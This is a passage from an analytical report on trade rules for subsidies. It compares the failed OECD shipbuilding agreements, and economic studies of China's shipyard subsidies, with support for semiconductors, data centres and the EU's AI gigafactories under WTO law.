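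South Korea failed to prove that the aid discriminated against its ships. The panel held that the payments fell under GATT Article III:8(b), which permits subsidies paid exclusively to domestic producers, and that the equal-treatment rule in Article I didn't apply to them. It also rejected a claim that the aid violated the SCM Agreement as an action against Korean subsidies. The panel's GATT reasoning supports Lee's view that the CHIPS Act grants are actionable and weakens Kim's argument that they breach Articles I and III.

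### Why later talks failed

A second attempt at an agreement had begun in December 2002, this time including China, Brazil, Russia, Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei) and several others. The participants accounted for more than 95% of world shipbuilding, according to Marine Link. OECD's *shipbuilding working party* describes the newcomers as negotiating on an equal footing with OECD members.

In September 2005 the chair paused the talks. Marine Link's *Shipbuilding Subsidy Talks Paused* (2005) reported that officials from 26 economies disagreed about how much leeway to give developing countries, and above all about whether to include rules on prices. The OECD gave up in December 2010. *OECD has decided to terminate negotiations on a Shipbuilding Agreement* (2010) gives pricing as the difference that governments couldn't bridge. (In Maritime Professional's *ICS* (2012), a shipowners' group put the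 end of the talks three years before June 2012, but OECD minutes confirm 2010.)

The European side wanted price rules as well as subsidy rules, perhaps partly because of DS273. Under a price rule, it would have had to prove only that Daewoo was selling ships too cheaply, not that Daewoo's creditors were subsidising the yard.

The argument against a price rule is that it can penalise a yard that gets no subsidy. Suppose a tanker needs $70 million of steel, parts and labour, and its share of the dock and other fixed costs is $30 million. In a slump, a yard that accepts $80 million loses $20 million on paper but is still $10 million better off than if it had left the dock empty. Under the 1994 code, investigators could compare the $80 million price with the full cost of $100 million plus profit.

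The third attempt started in April 2017. According to the OECD's *Summary Record of the 124th Session* (2017), Turkey and the EU wanted a binding text. Japan supported a negotiating group only if China took part. South Korea preferred a non-binding text and thought the prospect of a binding one might deter China from taking part.

South Korea had to defend itself at that meeting because its state banks were rescuing Daewoo's shipyard again. Its delegates said the banks were acting as creditors protecting their money. Japan's delegates answered that, by this reasoning, a state bank could do anything for a shipyard once it had lent the yard money. The European shipbuilders' association estimated the support at $10 billion or more and asked how the worst-performing company in South Korea had the largest order book in the world. Much the same dispute about creditors had already come up in the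 Hynix and DS273 cases, and no rule had settled it.

In November 2018, the European Commission insisted on strict price rules based on its 2005 proposal, according to MLIT's *第127回OECD造船部会の結果概要*. Japan wanted the rules to cover only low prices caused by subsidies. South Korea considered price rules unsuitable for shipbuilding but agreed to discuss them if China joined.

The talks ended on 13 December 2019. According to MLIT's *造船分野の公的支援等に関する国際規律策定の議論凍結、正式交渉入り断念* (2019), every government except South Korea's accepted the common goals, and the Europeans accused South Korea of hiding behind China. China had said it wanted to see whether an agreement was likely before deciding whether to take part. Since South Korea was one of the OECD members whose agreement was needed, it and China were waiting for each other. Japan is a rival shipbuilder and not a neutral source, but Lloyd's List's *South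 Korea frustrates OECD’s efforts in new shipbuilding competition regime* also named South Korea as the only holdout.

### The credit terms that do apply

A shipowner usually borrows most of the price of a ship, and governments help their yards by lending to foreign buyers or guaranteeing their loans. The current version of OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) took effect on 22 January 2026. Ships have their own terms under a related understanding:

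- The buyer pays at least 20% of the price by delivery.
- The buyer repays the rest within 12 years, in regular equal instalments.
- A government lending directly charges at least a reference rate, which is roughly the yield on government bonds plus a margin.

On a $100 million ship, then, a government can support a loan of up to $80 million, repaid in 24 half-yearly instalments of about $3.3 million. The minimum interest rate limits how much the loan can subsidize the buyer. If the reference rate is 5% and a government charges 3%, the buyer saves about $10 million in interest over the 12 years, or a tenth of the ship's price.

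The terms are formally a gentlemen's agreement, but the SCM Agreement gives them legal weight. Under item (k) of its list of export subsidies, an export credit that follows the interest rate provisions of the OECD Arrangement does not count as a prohibited subsidy. A government that lends at lower rates loses this protection and risks a complaint like DS273. The EU has written the Arrangement into its own law. China has not joined the Arrangement, although in 2017 it was discussing ship credit with OECD members in a separate group.

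The limits on loan repayment periods depend on what counts as a ship. In 2017 a buyer could have up to 12 years to repay a loan for a ship but only 8.5 for a mobile offshore unit, such as a floating drilling rig. Norway and Japan complained about the gap, since ships and offshore units are both large, expensive and movable.

The terms can also change without a new treaty, and members are now negotiating easier ones for cleaner ships. MLIT's *OECDにおける造船市場のモニタリングの強化や加盟国でのサプライチェーンの強化に向けた取組を提案* (2025) reported broad agreement, except on ships that carry fossil fuels. In April 2026 the members set a goal of reaching a final deal that October, according to MLIT's *OECDにおける造船市場のモニタリング強化に向けた取組を提案* (2026).

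### Monitoring and port fees

When the talks collapsed in 2019, the members agreed to a Japanese proposal to study ship prices and costs. The OECD has since compared 1,777 orders from 2020 to 2024. Chinese yards charged nearly 10% less than others for medium-sized container ships, about 14% less for the largest product tankers and about 5% less for gas carriers. Lower wages explain part of the gap. Subsidies, which the OECD puts at about 2.5% of Chinese shipbuilders' revenue in 2024, may explain some of the rest. The monitoring gives governments better evidence, but it doesn't oblige them to stop subsidizing shipbuilders.

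China's market share is now far larger than it was when the 1994 rules were negotiated. In the first nine months of 2026 its yards won 81.8% of the world's new orders, according to Chinese government figures in The Maritime Executive's *Port Fees for Chinese-Built Ships and Shipping to be Delayed by USTR*. The volume of those orders was up 163% on the year before. These figures are in deadweight tons, the weight a ship can carry, so simple bulk carriers and tankers count heavily. Measured in a unit that adjusts for the work each type of ship requires, China's share was about half of world deliveries since 2023 and nearly 60% of the order book in 2025, according to OECD's *Shipbuilding*.

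On either measure, the 1994 Agreement would no longer cover most of the industry. Its signatories built about four-fifths of the world's ships in 1998 and had agreed to review the text if their share fell below 70%.

The United States has gone back to Section 301, and in October 2025 it began charging port fees on ships built in China or operated by Chinese companies. China responded with fees on American-linked ships, which PortNews puts at 400 yuan ($60) per net ton, rising in steps to 1,120 yuan by April 2028. At the starting rate, the fee for a ship of 50,000 net tons would be $3 million per voyage, for up to five voyages a year. China exempts American-owned ships that were built in China, which gives American shipowners a reason to order from Chinese yards.

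Both governments suspended their fees on 10 November 2025 as part of a wider trade deal, less than four weeks after the fees began. They have since extended the suspension by two months. The American fees are suspended until the end of 9 January 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *USTR Extends Section 301 Maritime Fee, Cargo Handling Equipment Duty Suspension* (2026), and the Chinese ones until 10 January. The US Trade Representative received about 60 comments on the extension. Some warned of higher shipping costs and others argued that the fees would encourage investment in American yards, but the fees were in force too briefly to test either claim.

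Like the port ban in the 1994 pricing code, the American fees make a ship less useful to its owner because of who built it. But under the code, investigators would first have had to show that a particular yard had sold a ship too cheaply and injured a competitor, and a panel could have reviewed their finding. The port fees apply to Chinese-built ships as a class, whether or not the yard got a subsidy.

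### Which ship rules would suit chips?

Import duties often miss chips too, because most chips cross borders inside other products. Charging the producer directly would avoid this problem, but it would be hard to enforce. A port authority can easily find out who built a ship, while a customs officer can't see who made the chips in a car. AI servers are more like ships, because they are expensive, relatively few companies buy them in bulk, and the maker of the main chip is usually known. A sanction modelled on the port ban could plausibly work for AI servers, but is unlikely to work for the foundational chips in household appliances.

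A chip agreement could leave out the price rules that divided the ship negotiators. Ordinary anti-dumping duties already apply to chips imported on their own rather than inside other products, so governments wouldn't need a special pricing code for those. Such a code would also suit chips poorly, because a fab's fixed costs are very high and memory makers often sell below full cost in a slump, whether or not they are subsidised.

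The military exclusion would work poorly for chips, because an inspector can recognise a frigate by its structure but can't identify most military chips that way. Rules that exempted only chips for exclusively military use would exempt specialised parts, such as radiation-hardened chips, but still cover most of the chips that armed forces buy.

The near-total ban on subsidies is also unlikely to carry over to semiconductors. In 1994, the signatories were paying to keep yards open in an industry with too much capacity, and several of them wanted to stop. Governments that subsidise fabs today mostly want more capacity at home, partly as insurance. The Jones Act compromise may be a better model for them. Under a similar arrangement, a government could protect a secure-chip programme up to an agreed number of wafers a year, report its output and accept countermeasures if it exceeded the limit.

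The research limits and the duty to disclose would need little change to apply to chips. The ship credit terms would need more, because chip buyers don't take 12 years to pay. Credit limits could matter for chipmaking machines and perhaps for AI servers, though AI chips become outdated so quickly that loans for them should be much shorter than loans for ships.

China and Taiwan both took part in the ship negotiations from 2002 to 2005, which is an encouraging precedent because a chip agreement would need both to cover most of the world's fabs. The ship agreement's rule that every signatory had to ratify is worth avoiding, but dropping it would help less with chips than with ships. The ship agreement could have worked without the United States because American yards built so few merchant ships. But the United States and China are both among the five economies with the most fab capacity, and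 other governments would be reluctant to limit their own subsidies while either stayed out.

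## What do ship and chip subsidies do to prices, capacity and other countries?

The European Community lost much of its 2005 case against South Korean shipyards because it couldn't show that their subsidies had pushed down ship prices. Showing this requires an estimate of what the industry would have looked like without the subsidies. Economists have since made such estimates for China's shipyards and have begun to make them for chips.

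### Finding a hidden subsidy

In 2006 China's government named shipbuilding a strategic industry, and within a few years China's share of the market rose from 25% to 50%. Public records don't show how much help the yards got, so *Detection and Impact of Industrial Subsidies* (Kalouptsidi, 2018) infers it from how many ships they built. If a yard builds three ships in a quarter, the third must have been worth building at the going price, but a fourth must not have been. Many such choices, at different prices, show roughly what a ship costs the yard. From 2006 Chinese yards behaved as if each ship had become 13–20% cheaper to build, which amounts to a subsidy of $1.5–4.5 billion over 2006 to 2012.

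Kalouptsidi considered other explanations for the drop in Chinese costs. A worldwide change in technology is unlikely, because costs in Japan, South Korea and Europe showed no similar drop. Newer equipment at new yards can't explain it either, because costs also fell at Chinese yards that existed before 2001. But the method still counts anything else that cut costs only in China at that time as a subsidy. The study also covers only one class of ship, the Handysize bulk carrier.

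Kalouptsidi then removed the government's plan from the model. Without it, China's market share would have been less than half as large and Japan's 70% larger, according to Microeconomic Insights' *China's hidden shipbuilding subsidies and their impact on its industrial dominance*. The companies that ship cargo gained only about $400 million from the larger fleet. The subsidies mainly moved work from cheaper Japanese yards to more expensive Chinese ones.

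### What China got for $91 billion

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, extended the method to tankers, container ships and other bulk carriers, using data on individual yards from 1998 to 2014. Their model also lets yards open, close and invest. They estimate that China spent $91 billion between 2006 and 2013, mostly to get new yards started. The last column of the table gives the extra profit that Chinese yards earned for each dollar of subsidy, based on simulations up to 2050.

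| Subsidy | Examples | Amount, 2006–13 | Extra profit per $1, if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap coastal land, easier licences | $63 billion | 32 cents |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credits | $23 billion | 50 cents |
| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, faster tax write-offs | $5 billion | 74 cents |
| All three together | | $91 billion | 18 cents |

The combination did worse than any of its parts because entry subsidies attracted small, inefficient yards and the other two kept them in business. With the subsidies, 143 yards opened, compared with 64 in the simulation without them. When demand collapsed after the financial crisis, many of the new yards sat idle. By 2020 the number of active Chinese yards had fallen by almost half from its 2009 peak.

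Poor timing lowered the return on the subsidies. China paid out about 90% of the money during the boom of 2006–08, when yards were already busy and expansion was expensive. Production and investment subsidies paid in the boom would have returned 38 cents per dollar, while the same amount paid in the slump of 2009–13 would have returned 70. From 2013 China drew up a "White List" of favoured yards. The economists' ideal list would have raised the return from 37 cents per dollar to 71, but the government's list of 56 yards included only 31 of their picks and favoured state-owned companies.

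None of the versions Barwick and colleagues tested returned a full dollar for each dollar of subsidy. But profit may not have been the aim. China's plans set output targets, and each dollar of production or investment subsidy raised the industry's revenue by about $1.50. The navy may also have benefited. Thirteen state-owned yards build both warships and commercial ships, and their deliveries of both rose severalfold between 2006 and 2013. Barwick and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because the data are thin and the increase doesn't show that merchant-ship subsidies paid for any warships.

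The OECD estimates a much lower $21.3 billion in subsidies for Chinese shipbuilders from 2010 to 2024. That is about $1.4 billion a year, while Barwick and colleagues' $91 billion estimate averages $11.3 billion a year. Much of the gap arises because the OECD's period starts after the big spending of 2006–08. The OECD also counts only grants, income tax concessions and cheap loans, so it leaves out cheap land and steel. The $91 billion includes the value of easier licensing, which is not a financial contribution and therefore not a subsidy under the SCM Agreement, so a complainant at the WTO probably could not use the whole figure.

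### Who gained and lost abroad

Of China's extra production, 70% replaced ships that yards elsewhere would have built, and the other 30% added to the world's supply. South Korea's market share fell from 48% to 39% and Japan's from 23% to 20%. Chinese yards' gross profits rose by about $22 billion, a gain nearly offset by the roughly $21 billion in profit that South Korean and Japanese yards lost.

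The subsidies also lowered ship prices from 2009 to 2013, by 16.8% for bulk carriers, 14.8% for tankers and 4.2% for container ships. The European Community lacked this kind of evidence in 2005. A complainant that had it would still need to persuade a panel to accept the model's assumptions. It would also have to wait for such evidence, as the study came out more than a decade after most of the money had been spent.

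Shipowners, nearly all of them outside China, gained about $42 billion from lower prices. On these figures, the rest of the world as a whole gained from China's subsidies, and the losses fell on two shipbuilding countries.

Few foreign yards closed as a result of the subsidies, and those that did had accounted for 1.6% of world production. Europe's decline has been much steeper, but OECD figures show that the EU's share of deliveries had already fallen from over 20% in 2000 to about 10% by 2007, before most of the subsidised yards could have delivered many ships.

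The best economic case for the subsidies is that a larger fleet made Chinese trade cheaper. Barwick and colleagues estimate that freight rates for bulk carriers fell by about 6% and that China's trade grew by 5%, or $144 billion a year. That is 13 times the annual subsidy, but extra trade is not the same as extra income. If freight made up 5% of the value of the goods, a 6% fall in freight rates would save 0.3% of that value. On trade of $3 trillion, the saving would be about $9 billion a year, shared between China and its trading partners, while the subsidies cost about $11 billion a year.

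### Counting support for chips

The OECD measures chip subsidies by adding up the support it can find in companies' accounts. Between 2005 and 2024, these subsidies averaged just over 2% of chipmakers' revenue worldwide. For companies based in China, they reached nearly 10% in 2021 and 2022. Chip subsidies rose again in 2024, but sales rose by 30%, so subsidies fell slightly as a share of revenue.

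These figures have two large gaps. They don't yet include shares that governments buy on generous terms, which is how China's national chip fund provides much of its support. Many Chinese companies that used to list each grant now publish only a single total. The OECD also assigns each company to one home region, so an American grant to TSMC would count as support for a Taiwanese company.

In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) conclude that China is not an outlier. By their count of policies announced from 2010 to 2022, South Korea promised $51 of chip support for every $1,000 of its GDP, and China promised $42. A single $72 billion programme, announced in 2021, makes up nearly all of the South Korean figure.

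Both findings can be true because China's economy is very large compared with its chip industry, so the same support looks ordinary as a share of GDP but large as a share of chip sales. For a competitor, the share of sales is the better measure because it shows how far a subsidised company could cut its prices.

The support's effect on market share is less clear. The OECD's *Industrial subsidies* attributes about 22% of growing firms' gains in world market share between 2005 and 2023 to subsidies, but that figure covers all the industries in its database, not only chips. *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, by Zhu and Guo, uses the accounts of more than 5,300 listed companies to dispute that subsidies are the main reason Chinese firms compete well.

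### Learning that crosses borders

Chip plants' production costs fall as they gain experience, which could reverse the case for limits on chip subsidies. Barwick and colleagues found no sign of this effect in Chinese shipyards, because the technology for bulk carriers and tankers is decades old.

Goldberg and colleagues estimated how much, using 17,089 survey responses from companies that design chips and pay others to make them. The responses cover 2004 to 2019 and include the price, quantity and country of each order. In their model, a country's experience with a type of chip is the sum of:

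- the wafers of that type it has already made
- 0.18 times the wafers it has made of other types
- 0.14 times the wafers of that type made in other countries

Cost is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.36. Doubling experience multiplies the cost by 2^−0.36, or 0.78, so it falls by 22%.

A chipmaker learns only about a seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one of its own, but far more wafers are made abroad. Say a country has made 100,000 wafers of some type and the rest of the world has made 1 million. Leaving out other types of chip, the country's experience is equivalent to 100,000 + 140,000 = 240,000 of its own wafers. If a foreign subsidy leads to another 500,000 wafers abroad, that figure rises to 310,000 and the country's costs fall by about 9%, though it may also lose customers to the subsidised plants.

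The evidence for this effect is indirect. The first countries to make a new chip technology charge high prices that fall quickly. Countries that start later charge less from the beginning, as China did with 90-nanometre chips, and Goldberg and colleagues take this as a sign that latecomers have learned from the leaders. If they assume no learning between countries or between types of chip, they estimate a learning rate of only 4.5%. But a latecomer's prices could also start low because its government subsidises the first years of production, and Goldberg and colleagues can't rule this out for China. They point out that other latecomers show the same pattern. This gives their interpretation some support, though several of those governments also subsidised chips.

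The model also gives a rough measure of production subsidies, based on cost differences that nothing else in it explains. Costs were lower than in Taiwan by 6.8% in Japan, 6.6% in South Korea, 6.3% in China and 4.3% in the United States. As with ships, this measure would include any other advantage the researchers failed to measure.

Chipmakers probably learn from those abroad through customers who order from several countries, equipment suppliers, licences, joint research and engineers who change jobs. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Companies and governments can block this learning, and export controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to do so.

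### A subsidy race in numbers

Suppose countries A and B both make and export chips. A subsidy costs either government $10 billion over ten years and brings its own companies and chip buyers $13 billion, a net gain of $3 billion. The other country's chipmakers lose $9 billion in profit, while its chip buyers save $2 billion, so that country is $7 billion worse off. (All of these numbers are invented, and the effects simply add up.)

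If B doesn't subsidise, A gains $3 billion by subsidising. If B subsidises, A loses $4 billion if it also subsidises and $7 billion if it doesn't. A is therefore better off subsidising either way, and so is B. But when both subsidise, each ends up $4 billion worse off than under a ban that both obeyed.

The result changes if the subsidies have other benefits:

| Case | A subsidises alone | Both subsidise | Would a ban help them? |
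|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry only | A +3, B −7 | −4 each | Yes |
| Learning also saves the other country $6 billion | A +3, B −1 | +2 each | No |
| A home fab also insures against a supply cut, with a 2% chance a year | A +8.5, B −7 | +1.5 each | No |
| The same insurance, with a 1% chance a year | A +5.9, B −7 | −1.1 each | Yes |

(Figures are in billions of dollars.)

In the learning case, both countries do better in a race than under a ban. Goldberg and colleagues call this a possible "race to the top", but have not yet simulated it with their model. If export controls stop the learning, the $6 billion disappears and the first row's outcome applies again. Subsidising domestic chipmakers while cutting off a rival's access to technology therefore harms the rival more than the subsidy alone would.

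Learning could also leave the world with too few subsidies. If two countries could each offer a subsidy that lost them $2 billion but gained the other $5 billion, each would gain $3 billion if both subsidised, but neither would want to pay. They would need an agreement committing both to subsidise.

The insurance cases assume that a home fab would prevent $30 billion of losses if foreign supplies were cut off. If the chance of a cutoff is 2% a year, it is about 18% over ten years, and the insurance is worth $5.5 billion. At 1% a year, it is worth only $2.9 billion. The ban stops being worthwhile at about 1.4% a year, and no one can estimate the risk of a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan that precisely. The insurance would also be worth less if A could rely on B's fab in a crisis. Two friendly countries might then need only one subsidised plant between them, if each trusted the other not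 to keep all the chips for itself.

The table leaves out countries that make no chips. They would usually gain from the subsidy race, as most shipowners did from China's subsidies. Bown notes that buyers in an importing country normally gain more from cheaper imports than its producers immediately lose. The first row describes countries that compete for exports and profits, and a subsidy ban that benefited them could raise prices for everyone else.

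### From ships to AI chips

The results for ships probably apply best to foundational chips, because their technology is mature and many companies compete on price. Producers also have less left to learn, because each further 22% fall in cost requires a doubling of experience, which takes an enormous number of wafers after decades of production. New plants for such chips are therefore likely to take sales from existing producers and push prices down, as the Chinese shipyards did.

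AI chips have more room for learning because they use new processes. But Goldberg and colleagues' data end in 2019, before the current generation of AI chips, and leave out memory, the most expensive part of a leading AI chip. Goldberg and colleagues cite older research that found learning rates of 20–30% for standard memory chips, but those rates may or may not hold for the stacked memory in AI chips.

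Chipmaking also differs from shipbuilding in its profits. Shipyards earn thin margins, and when Barwick and colleagues removed the yards' market power from their model, the return on China's subsidies fell only from 18% to 14%. The few companies that supply AI chips have far more market power, so a subsidy could capture more profit from a foreign rival. But a country that subsidises a foreign-owned fab may not keep that profit.

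AI chips are also scarce now, so new plants would relieve a shortage before they took sales from competitors. In 2006, China's new shipyards looked like a response to a shortage too. But shipyards, like fabs, take a few years to build, and many opened just before orders collapsed.

None of this research estimates the value of secure supply. The losses from the last chip shortage give some idea of what a cutoff might cost, but not of how likely a cutoff is or how much of those losses a domestic fab would have prevented.

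Governments have mostly given economic reasons for subsidising chips. Of the 58 chip policies that Goldberg and colleagues examined, governments cited economic growth and development for 38 and international competitiveness for 23, but resilience for only ten and national security for six. Official documents may understate military motives, and security became a more common reason after 2018. Still, governments promised growth from most of these policies, and the results of ship subsidies are a reason to be cautious about expecting it.

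## Do subsidy rules reach data centres and rented computing power?

An AI developer in Brazil can import a server from the United States or rent time on the same server in Virginia. The imported server is a good, so the SCM Agreement applies to any subsidy it benefited from. Brazil could impose a countervailing duty if subsidised imports injured Brazilian server makers. Rented computing power is a service, which the SCM Agreement does not cover. It does not pass through customs, so Brazil could not charge a duty on it.

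### What the services agreement requires

Services have their own WTO treaty, the GATS, set out in *The General Agreement on Trade in Services and Related Instruments* (1994). It applies whether a cloud company supplies computing power across a border or builds a data centre in the customer's country. It also covers measures by regional and local governments, such as a tax break from Virginia.

The GATS doesn't define a subsidy, ban any kind of subsidy or provide for countervailing duties. Article XV only obliges members to negotiate rules and exchange information. A member that thinks another's subsidy is hurting it can ask for talks, and the other must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

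Two general rules still apply. Article II requires a member to treat services and suppliers from all other members equally well. Article XVII, on national treatment, requires a member to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own, but only in sectors where it has made a commitment. The WTO's *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments* (2001) confirm that both rules cover subsidies.

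The guidelines also say that a government doesn't have to subsidise suppliers located abroad. Suppose a country with a full commitment on computing services pays every data centre on its territory 20% of its costs. It must pay foreign-owned data centres there too. But a company that serves the same customers from across the border gets nothing, and its government has no claim, no matter how many customers the company loses. (The guidelines are not a formal legal interpretation, so a panel could disagree.)

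It isn't always clear which commitment covers cloud computing. Most members described their commitments using a UN classification from 1991, which includes data processing and computer "time-sharing". The United States regards cloud computing as a computer service, while China regulates it as a telecoms service, a sector in which it promised foreigners less.

WTO members began the Article XV talks in 1995 and have not agreed on any rules. In 2005, ministers in Hong Kong were still asking for a possible working definition of a subsidy, according to APEC's *Subsidies in the GATS* (2006). Third World Network reported that the working party met three times in the year to late 2009 with subsidies on its agenda. The topic seems to have faded since. *出席 2025 年第三季 WTO 服務週報告* (詹, 2025), a summary of a week of WTO services meetings for Taiwan's trade administration, does not list subsidies among the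 main topics. Sauvé and Soprana think consensus is unlikely because governments value their freedom to support services.

### Four kinds of support

Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so a foreign rival needs its own government to act for it.

| Support | Main rule | Could a rival's government complain? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax exemption for a data centre | GATS national treatment, where committed | Only if foreign-owned data centres in the same place get worse terms |
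| Cheap electricity for a data centre | GATS national treatment, where committed | Only on the same ground |
| State-owned AI computer, free to researchers | Possibly none | Probably not, unless the users make goods |
| Grant for buying domestic chips | SCM Agreement's local-content ban | Yes, without proving harm |

According to 1619 Education, 37 US states offer tax exemptions for data centres, mostly from sales tax. Virginia's exemption saved data centres $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) puts the latest yearly figure at $1.6 billion. State auditors estimated that each dollar of forgone tax brought in about 48 cents of other state revenue, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Virginia's legislators considered ending the exemption in 2026 but kept it. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution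 (2026), Texas predicted in 2023 that its exemption would cost about $130 million in 2025, but it cost more than $1 billion. The federal government also exempts chips for American data centres from its chip tariffs.

National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that sales tax exemptions for data centre equipment are not subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment. This would be a serious defence under the SCM Agreement, which counts forgone revenue only if it was "otherwise due". But Fortune (2026) notes that data centres must meet a minimum threshold to qualify, which varies by state. If a small data centre pays the tax and a large one in the same state doesn't, the exemption is hard to describe as the ordinary treatment of equipment.

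Under the GATS, a complainant would have to show discrimination against foreign suppliers. High thresholds seem to discriminate by size rather than nationality, because a large foreign operator can meet them too. A complainant could still argue that they favour the large American companies, since the WTO guidelines accept that identical rules can discriminate in practice.

If a state utility sold electricity at a discount, another government could challenge the discount as an actionable subsidy if it went to a fab, but not if it went to a data centre, because a data centre sells a service. A medium-sized EU gigafactory, described below, must eventually support at least 120 megawatts of computing equipment. A data centre drawing that much all year would use about 1.05 million megawatt-hours, so a discount of €20 per megawatt-hour would save it €21 million.

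A sales tax exemption on electricity is worth less. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax on both electricity and equipment, according to Pluribus News. At the state rate of 6.25%, the electricity exemption saves about $3.1 million on a $50 million bill.

The EU and participating countries fund supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Its 19 "AI factories" offer free support to start-ups and other small companies, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026).

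The GATS doesn't apply to a service that a government supplies "neither on a commercial basis, nor in competition" with others. A government computer that university physicists use for free meets the first condition. It may not meet the second, because the physicists could have rented computing power from Amazon, and the second condition is even harder to meet when the users are start-ups. Even if the GATS applies, the EU made no promises on research subsidies in its 1994 commitments, and it reserved the right to subsidise services within the public sector. A foreign cloud company that lost customers to a free European supercomputer would therefore probably have no remedy.

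In 2024 Beijing's city government drafted a policy to subsidise local companies that buy Chinese-made graphics processors for computing services, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. The companies sell a service, but the subsidy depends on their buying domestic goods, so the ban on local-content subsidies applies. The draft didn't disclose the amount, but a complainant wouldn't need to know it to challenge the policy.

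The United States has the most obvious interest in complaining, since Nvidia and AMD make the chips that such a grant disfavours. US export controls would not defeat the claim, though they might if the US had to prove displacement. But China could block any ruling in a US case by appealing it. The EU could get a binding ruling through the arbitration arrangement it shares with China, but it has few AI chips to sell.

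### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU's largest compute programme would use public money to buy computing time. It wants private consortia to build up to seven very large data centres, called AI gigafactories. Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allowed the EU to pay part of the cost of the computing equipment or to commit to buying time on it. The call for bids, published in July 2026, chose the second option. These are the amounts in EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Tender Specifications* (2026):

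| | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum computing power, in Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent | 25,000, rising to 75,000 | 40,000, rising to 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, both phases | Up to €500 million | Up to €1 billion |

National governments have to at least match the EU's €5 billion, which would bring public spending to about €10 billion. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) says this could attract another €20 billion from private investors. Only €1 billion of the EU's share is firm, because the rest depends on its next long-term budget.

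The EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. For a medium-sized site with €3 billion of equipment, that limit would be €510 million, so the €500 million ceiling would apply first. With an equal national contribution, public purchases would equal a third of the equipment's cost.

A government that rents computing power at a fair price is not giving a subsidy. If it pays too much, a complainant would still have to show that a government's purchase of services can count as a subsidy, a question the Boeing case left open.

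The evidence on price is mixed. The tender requires the volume discounts that a large long-term customer would normally get. But in answers to questions published before the call, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking said the purchases would be worth as much as an equipment grant, with an allowance for the project's cost of capital. This suggests officials based the sum on what the builders needed rather than on how much computing time the public sector would use.

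Buying computing time also affects how state aid rules apply. The tender says that national money beyond the EU's contribution must comply with those rules, which implies that national money matching the contribution need not. The reasoning seems to be that a payment is state aid only if the decision to make it is attributable to a member state. To support what they call "non-imputability", the organisers give national governments no role in choosing the winners. They also warned that a government would cast doubt on non-imputability if it offered to fund only single-country projects.

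In December 2025 a Polish minister said that the state aid rules needed clarification, Damiani reported. In Spain, the national and Catalan governments belong to the consortium that plans to bid, so any investment they make in it would presumably have to be on market terms or get the Commission's approval. None of this would help the EU at the WTO, where the definition of a subsidy covers money from any government or public body.

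China may have the best grounds for a complaint. Bidders have to come from countries in the EU's research and computing programmes, OECD members or countries with a suitable cooperation agreement, which appears to exclude China. The EU says it is protecting its essential interests and that the WTO's procurement agreement doesn't apply. Djaghe notes that WTO members outside that agreement, which include China, have no right to sell services to foreign governments. The GATS, however, exempts only purchases for governmental purposes, not those meant to supply commercial services. The EU plans to give small companies some of its computing time free for their own innovation, and China could argue that this is a commercial use.

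American companies have less reason to object, although the lead member of each consortium must be under EU control. AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent to supply hardware, and American cloud companies may rent capacity in the gigafactories. Amazon, Microsoft and Google will probably account for about 65% of European data centre demand by 2028, according to a Commission estimate in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

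The tender encourages but doesn't require bidders to introduce European chips in the second phase. However, evaluators will consider plans for European technology when they score the bids. If a bid won because it promised European chips, another government could argue that the award was in practice conditional on using them.

So far there is no AI gigafactory award to challenge. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that no consortium had bid by late October. The deadline for large sites is 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the deadline for medium-sized sites is now 4 February 2027, to give governments time to finish their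 budgets.

### When cheap computing helps a manufacturer

Chinese cities subsidise the customers of data centres by giving them vouchers:

- Shanghai offered 600 million yuan ($84 million) of vouchers in July 2025, covering up to 30% of the cost of renting AI computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). A March 2026 news item, GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026), gives a higher yearly figure.
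- Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan a year and pays up to 50% of the rent, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power*.
- Beijing E-Town, an industrial district, pays up to 65% of the price of AI model services, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026).

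If a start-up uses a computing voucher to build a chatbot, both the computing and the product are services, so only the GATS applies. The SCM Agreement applies if the recipient makes goods, because its definition of a subsidy includes services that a government provides or pays for. In the Boeing case, NASA's laboratories and staff counted as support for aircraft. Shanghai announced aid of this kind for manufacturers in July 2026, including up to 40 million yuan for renting AI computing (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing*, 2026).

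Proving harm would still be difficult. If a machine-tool maker with sales of 10 billion yuan received the full 40 million, the subsidy would be 0.4% of sales, too little for a countervailing duty. A serious prejudice claim has no such minimum, but a complainant would struggle to show that a subsidy of 0.4% caused anyone to lose a sale. The company might also use the computing power for payroll, customer service and designing next year's model, and only some of those uses affect the price of the machines it exports now.

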